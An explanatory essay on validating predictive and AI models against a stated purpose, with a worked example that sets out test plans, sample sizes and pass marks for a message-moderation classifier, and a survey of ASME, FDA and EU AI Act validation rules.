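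Oreskes and colleagues criticized a practice that closely resembles tuning on a test set. Some hydrologists adjusted a groundwater model to half of their data and "verified" it on the other half. The model usually matched the second half poorly, so they adjusted it again, and the second half became part of the fitting. Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what happened later. None of the models had predicted accurately, in several cases because modelers had fitted them to short records that missed much of the natural variation.

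A team working on nuclear waste disposal thought that testing a model under conditions irrelevant to the regulations wasted money and could lead people to reject an adequate model. Oreskes and colleagues replied that success in varied conditions supports the ideas behind a model, while failure helps show where those ideas stop working. Which side is right depends on whether a direct test is possible. As advocates of targeted validation point out, a hospital that can test a model on its own patients learns little more from testing it in a distant city. But nobody can watch a waste repository for thousands of years before approving it, so tests in other conditions are some of the best evidence available.

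### Prediction, explanation and illustration

People who simulate societies build models to inform practical decisions, but also to explain events, describe a case, explore a theory, illustrate an idea, suggest an analogy or help a group reach a shared understanding. Evidence that a model serves one of these purposes may not be evidence that it serves another.

| Purpose | What the modeler has to show | What this does not establish |
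|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Repeated success on data that were unknown to the modeler | Why the predictions succeed |
| Explanation | Plausible mechanisms that produce the known outcome, even when incidental details change | That the model can predict new outcomes |
| Illustration | One clear example of how something could happen | That it did happen that way |

A model meant for prediction should be tested on data that did not exist when the modeler made the prediction. This standard is stricter than a held-out test, because a modeler who already has the held-out data can revise the model after a poor result, or publish only if the result is good. Using new data rules out such revision, and a public record of every prediction helps prevent selective publication.

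Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is a successful illustration. Its neighborhoods become sharply divided even when each household wants only about 30 percent of its neighbors to be like itself. The result refuted the assumption that sharp segregation must come from strong prejudice. To show what had caused segregation in Chicago, Schelling would have needed evidence about the city's residents and institutions.

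*The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome, left the purpose of its model unclear. Its simulations illustrated how delayed feedback between population, industry and resources could lead to collapse. The report warned that its graphs were not exact predictions, but also called the model useful to decision-makers without making clear how. Many readers took the graphs as forecasts, and critics attacked them as such.

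Researchers in the Cévennes, in southern France, made a model for a role-playing game about pine trees spreading into pastures. After playing, a group of farmers wanted to use the model to plan their land management. The model had helped people discuss the problem, but it was not precise enough for deciding what to do in each place, so the researchers built a version with finer spatial detail.

### From a purpose to a test

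Once the purpose is clear, an evaluator can derive validation criteria from it. Each criterion consists of a measure, a source of data and a pass mark, all fixed before the test. The following order works for most predictive models.

1. State the purpose in full, including what each kind of error would cost.
2. List the bridging assumptions between the existing score and that purpose, covering the population, the measure, the recorded outcome and the way people will use the output.
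3. Rank the assumptions by how much harm would follow if they were false, and by how doubtful they are.
4. For each important assumption, choose data that could show it to be false, a measure, a baseline and a pass mark.
5. Record these choices, with the date, before anyone sees the results.
6. Run the tests on data that played no part in building the model.
7. Report the results together with the assumptions that remain untested.
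8. Repeat the most important tests during use, both on a schedule and after any change to the model or its setting.

In *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, Camacho (2025) advises developers to test on independent data, make the test resemble the real application, choose a measure that fits the application, report baselines, and consider both statistical and practical significance when they compare models.

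Camacho recommends making a test realistic by asking what information will be available when people use the model and withholding everything else. If a process changes over time and developers plan to update the model once a year, the test data should come from a year after the training data. If the model has to work in any laboratory, the test samples should come from a laboratory that did not supply the training data.

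His simulations show that rare outcomes can make a familiar measure misleading. He tested one classifier on ten samples of 1,000 cases. When 30 percent of cases were positive, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. When only 1 percent were positive, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.89, because each sample had only about ten positive cases. With outcomes this rare, a rule that always predicts "negative" also scored better on error count, until he counted each missed positive case as 100 errors.

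Camacho also suggests an easy check that he calls a null example. The developer shuffles the recorded outcomes so that they are unrelated to the inputs, then runs the entire procedure again. The score should fall to chance. If it doesn't, information about the test outcomes is probably leaking into the model.

When two models score about the same, he recommends choosing the more convenient one. In one of his examples, two methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.26). Another method was somewhat less accurate but ran in 1.3 seconds, while the rest took 17 to 26 seconds, so it could be the practical choice for someone who has to rebuild the model often.

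None of these rules helps if the recorded outcome is the wrong one. Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. If raters labeled messages "harmful" mainly because they contained swear words, a model's accuracy on those messages would show how well it detects swearing. In a 2025 review of 445 language model benchmarks, Andrew Bean and his colleagues found that many used vague or disputed definitions of what they claimed to measure. Only about one in six used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

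*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways a measure can fail to measure what it is meant to measure. It may cover only part of the ability, such as the part that AI makes easier, or it may reward something irrelevant, such as fluent or lengthy writing. An evaluator can look for these problems by asking experts in the subject to find cases where they disagree with the score, and then working out whether the score or the experts are wrong.

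### One classifier, two plans

Suppose a messaging platform has a classifier that flags harmful messages in English. On held-out data, it flags 80 percent of harmful messages (a sensitivity of 0.80) and leaves 95 percent of harmless messages alone (a specificity of 0.95). About 1 percent of messages are harmful. For 100,000 messages, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
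| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

The classifier's accuracy is 94.9 percent, lower than the 99 percent the platform would get by calling every message harmless. It flags 5.75 percent of messages, almost six times the share that are actually harmful, and only 14 percent of the messages it flags are harmful. Whether it is good enough depends on what the platform wants to use it for.

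#### Estimating the monthly rate

The platform's safety team wants to publish the share of English messages that are harmful each month, to within 0.2 percentage points. The team does not need to know which messages they are. If π is the true share, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the share q that the classifier flags is

q = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp).

Solving for π gives

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

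With the platform's figures, this is (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0075/0.75 = 1 percent. The correction works like the wind equation for the rain gauge. It recovers the true rate from a flag rate that is far too high, as long as both error rates have not changed since the test.

An unnoticed change in specificity distorts the corrected estimate more than one in sensitivity, because 99 percent of messages are harmless. If sensitivity has fallen to 0.70, the estimate is 0.87 percent, which is still within the margin. If specificity has fallen from 0.95 to 0.94, the estimate is 2.3 percent, and if it has risen to 0.96, the estimate is below zero. A new slang word that led the classifier to flag slightly more harmless messages could therefore double the estimated rate of harm.

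The assumption to worry about is therefore that specificity stays stable. To estimate the rate to within 0.2 points, the team would have to know specificity to within about 0.15 points, which requires about 81,000 labeled harmless messages. But the team could get the same precision without a classifier by labeling about 9,500 random messages a month.

A better plan combines the two methods. Each month, raters label random samples of flagged and unflagged messages. The team then calculates

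rate = 0.0575 × (harmful share of the flagged sample) + 0.9425 × (harmful share of the unflagged sample),

replacing 0.0575 and 0.9425 with that month's figures. About 3,850 labels are enough, roughly 1,200 of them for flagged messages. The margin is approximate, because the unflagged sample would contain only five or six harmful messages. This estimate does not depend on the old sensitivity or specificity at all. A worse classifier would make it less precise without biasing it.

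The estimate still assumes that the raters label messages correctly. If they mistakenly call one in 200 harmless messages harmful, the estimate rises from 1.0 to about 1.5 percent. A second rater should therefore check every message that the first calls harmful.

#### Blocking messages in another language

Now suppose the platform wants to use the same classifier to block Indonesian messages before anyone receives them. Each wrongly blocked message would affect a particular sender, so errors would no longer cancel out as they do in a total. Even if the English figures held for Indonesian, 86 percent of the blocked messages would be harmless.

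The pass mark depends on how the platform weighs the two errors. If it considers blocking a harmless message as bad as delivering a harmful one, blocking does more good than harm only when more than half of the blocked messages are harmful. This is the same as requiring a positive net benefit at a threshold of 50 percent. If 1 percent of messages are harmful and sensitivity is 80 percent, specificity has to be at least 99.2 percent. To reach that, the team would have to make the classifier flag fewer messages, which would also lower its sensitivity.

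Suppose the team decides that the filter must block at least 60 percent of harmful messages and no more than 0.5 percent of harmless ones. If 1 percent of messages are harmful, a filter within these limits makes at least 600 correct blocks and at most 495 wrong ones per 100,000 messages, so at least half of its blocks are right. But the limits guarantee this only if at least 0.83 percent of Indonesian messages are harmful. If the rate is 0.3 percent, a filter exactly at both limits would be right in only about 27 percent of its blocks. The team therefore also has to measure what share of Indonesian messages are harmful.

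The team can do this while testing the filter by running it silently, so that it scores messages without blocking any. Raters who are fluent in Indonesian then label a random sample without seeing the scores. If the filter catches 70 percent of the harmful messages in the sample, the sample needs about 80 harmful messages to put the lower end of the 95 percent interval at 60 percent. At a 1 percent rate of harm, finding 80 takes about 8,000 random messages. Those would include far more harmless messages than the team needs to check the other limit.

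| | Estimate the monthly English rate | Block Indonesian messages live |
|---|---|---|
| Most harmful false assumption | The error rates have not changed since the test | The classifier understands harmless Indonesian messages well enough |
| Test data | About 3,850 labeled messages a month, from both flagged and unflagged messages | About 8,000 random messages from a silent run |
| Measure | Margin of error of the estimated rate | Share of harmful and of harmless messages blocked, and share of blocks that are right |
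| Baseline | A random sample of the same size, which has a margin of about 0.31 points | No filter, and a simple list of banned words |
| Pass mark | At most 0.2 points | At least 60 percent, at most 0.5 percent, and at least half |
| Recheck | New labels every month | Weekly samples of blocked and delivered messages, and a new silent run after each update |

The same classifier could pass one plan and fail the other. It could also fail both and still be useful for deciding which messages human moderators should read first, which would be a third purpose with its own criteria.

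A silent run cannot show how people will react. Senders may reword blocked messages to get past the filter, and people whose harmless messages disappear may leave. To measure these effects, the platform could switch the filter on only in randomly chosen communities. Randomizing individual users would work less well because people with the filter exchange messages with people without it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers trials that measure how access to AI affects people, and much of its advice applies here. Researchers should use the same version of the model throughout, watch for people in the control group who use the AI anyway, and choose groups that do not influence each other. Its 33 guidelines are grouped under five principles, which concern whether the measure captures what it is meant to measure, whether the AI caused the difference,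 where else the result applies, whether the statistics support it, and whether others can check it.

Strength on one principle does not make up for weakness on another. A perfectly randomized trial that counts only blocked swear words gives a reliable count, but it does not show how well the filter blocks harmful messages. The platform should therefore not average its criteria into one grade, because a filter that blocks nearly all harmful messages could then pass while blocking far too many harmless ones.

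The guidelines also include a template for reporting a result, which covers the population, the AI system, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period, and includes a statement that broader claims need further evidence. The platform might report that the filter blocked 68 percent of harmful Indonesian messages in March, compared with 31 percent for the list of banned words, and that these figures do not cover other languages or later versions of the filter. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

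### Official rules built on stated use

Several regulators and standards bodies tie the evidence they expect to a stated use. ASME, an American engineering society, published its V&V 40 standard in 2018 for computer models of medical devices. A manufacturer first states the question the model will help answer and the model's "context of use", meaning its role and scope in answering that question. The manufacturer then assesses the risk, based on how much the model influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be, and a higher risk calls for stronger evidence.

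Tina Morrison and colleagues illustrated in 2019 how a model's purpose affects the validation it needs, using a simulation of how centrifugal pumps damage red blood cells. They considered a pump used during heart surgery and one that assists a failing heart for much longer. The equations are the same for both, but the simulation needs stronger validation evidence for the second pump because a mistake could do more harm.

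In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a similar framework for AI that supports decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It has seven steps: define the question, define the context of use, assess the risk, plan the tests, carry them out, document the results, and decide whether the model is adequate. In one of the agency's examples, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect, so the model has a lot of influence and an error could have serious consequences. In another, a model checks how full vials are, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials independently, so the model has less influence.

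Camacho notes that the European Union's AI Act makes validation a legal requirement. The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as described in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. Providers of high-risk systems must define metrics and thresholds that suit this purpose before they test the systems against them. They must also consider risks from misuse that they could reasonably foresee, so they can't avoid a problem just by leaving it out of the instructions.

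| Rule | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ASME V&V 40 | Computer models of medical devices | Voluntary standard, published in 2018 |
| FDA credibility framework for AI | AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs | Issued as nonbinding draft guidance in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products | Law in force since August 2024; most high-risk duties originally due in August 2026, with a delay to as late as December 2027 or August 2028 proposed in November 2025 |

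The rules differ in who judges the purpose. Under the American frameworks, a company can discuss its context of use with the regulator before testing. Under the EU Act, the provider defines the intended purpose and, for many high-risk systems, also carries out the assessment. None of the three rules sets a general passing threshold, such as a minimum accuracy, because the right threshold depends on the use.

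### Cost

Validating a model for a purpose takes more resources than scoring it on held-out data. Camacho says that a fully representative test set is difficult, expensive or even unrealistic to gather. A blood test meant for everyone would need samples from both sexes and from many ancestries, places and laboratories. He recommends narrowing the population to one that developers can sample, and stating that restriction in the report.

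Running the quickest tests first can save much of the labeling work. The platform can tell without new data that most of the messages its classifier would block with its English settings would be harmless. A sample of a few hundred Indonesian messages could then show whether the filter fails badly. Labeling 8,000 messages is justified only if the filter passes both checks, since it would take one person about 33 hours at 15 seconds per message.

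*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cautions small organizations against adopting only the easier parts of a demanding standard for trials, because the parts depend on each other. For example, an analysis of subgroups means little without enough participants. The paper suggests shared templates and calculators to make the whole standard easier to meet. An organization that lacks the resources for an essential test can still choose a less risky use, such as having the model advise a person who checks every case.

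### Models with no single purpose

The developer of a general-purpose language model cannot list everything that people will do with it. Averaging scores over many tasks does not solve this problem. A model that scores 95 percent on nine tasks and 45 percent on a tenth averages 90 percent, but that average is of no use to someone who needs the tenth.

It makes more sense to divide validation between the developer and the company that builds a product on the model. The developer can test properties that matter in many uses, such as performance in different languages, and can separately test the most common and most dangerous uses. The company knows its own users and can validate its product. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, a company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the duties of a provider.

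This division does not cover people who use a general assistant directly, as many do for medical questions, because no company in between has stated a purpose. Only the developer can then study what people use the assistant for and test those uses. The results of these tests also go out of date quickly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats a single trial as evidence about one model version, task and group of users, not about AI in general.

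### Purposes chosen to suit the model

A developer whose model fails a test can always find some purpose that it serves. Oreskes and colleagues noticed this problem in work on nuclear waste. One hydrologist had proposed that if nobody could predict a quantity accurately enough, modelers should switch to a more plausible criterion that was still acceptable for the problem. Oreskes and colleagues asked who decides what is plausible and acceptable. Another team called a model adequate if it served to show compliance with federal regulations, which left open whether the regulations themselves were adequate.

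Yet Parker also moves to an easier purpose when she answers the charge that her standard is too demanding. This is legitimate if the decision changes too. Climate scientists who switch from forecasting to identifying possible outcomes can tell a city which outcomes to prepare for, but they can no longer tell it how high to build its sea wall as if they had a forecast. If the platform's filter fails and the team relabels it as a tool for ranking messages, moderators must read the messages before any are blocked. The relabeling is an evasion if the filter still blocks messages without that review.

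Several precautions make it harder for a developer to choose a purpose or pass marks to suit the model. The people whom errors would harm, or someone who represents them, should help set both. The developer should keep a copy of the original plan and publish any changes with reasons. A revised purpose also needs new test data, because a developer who has seen the results can choose a purpose that the model seems to suit only by chance in that sample.
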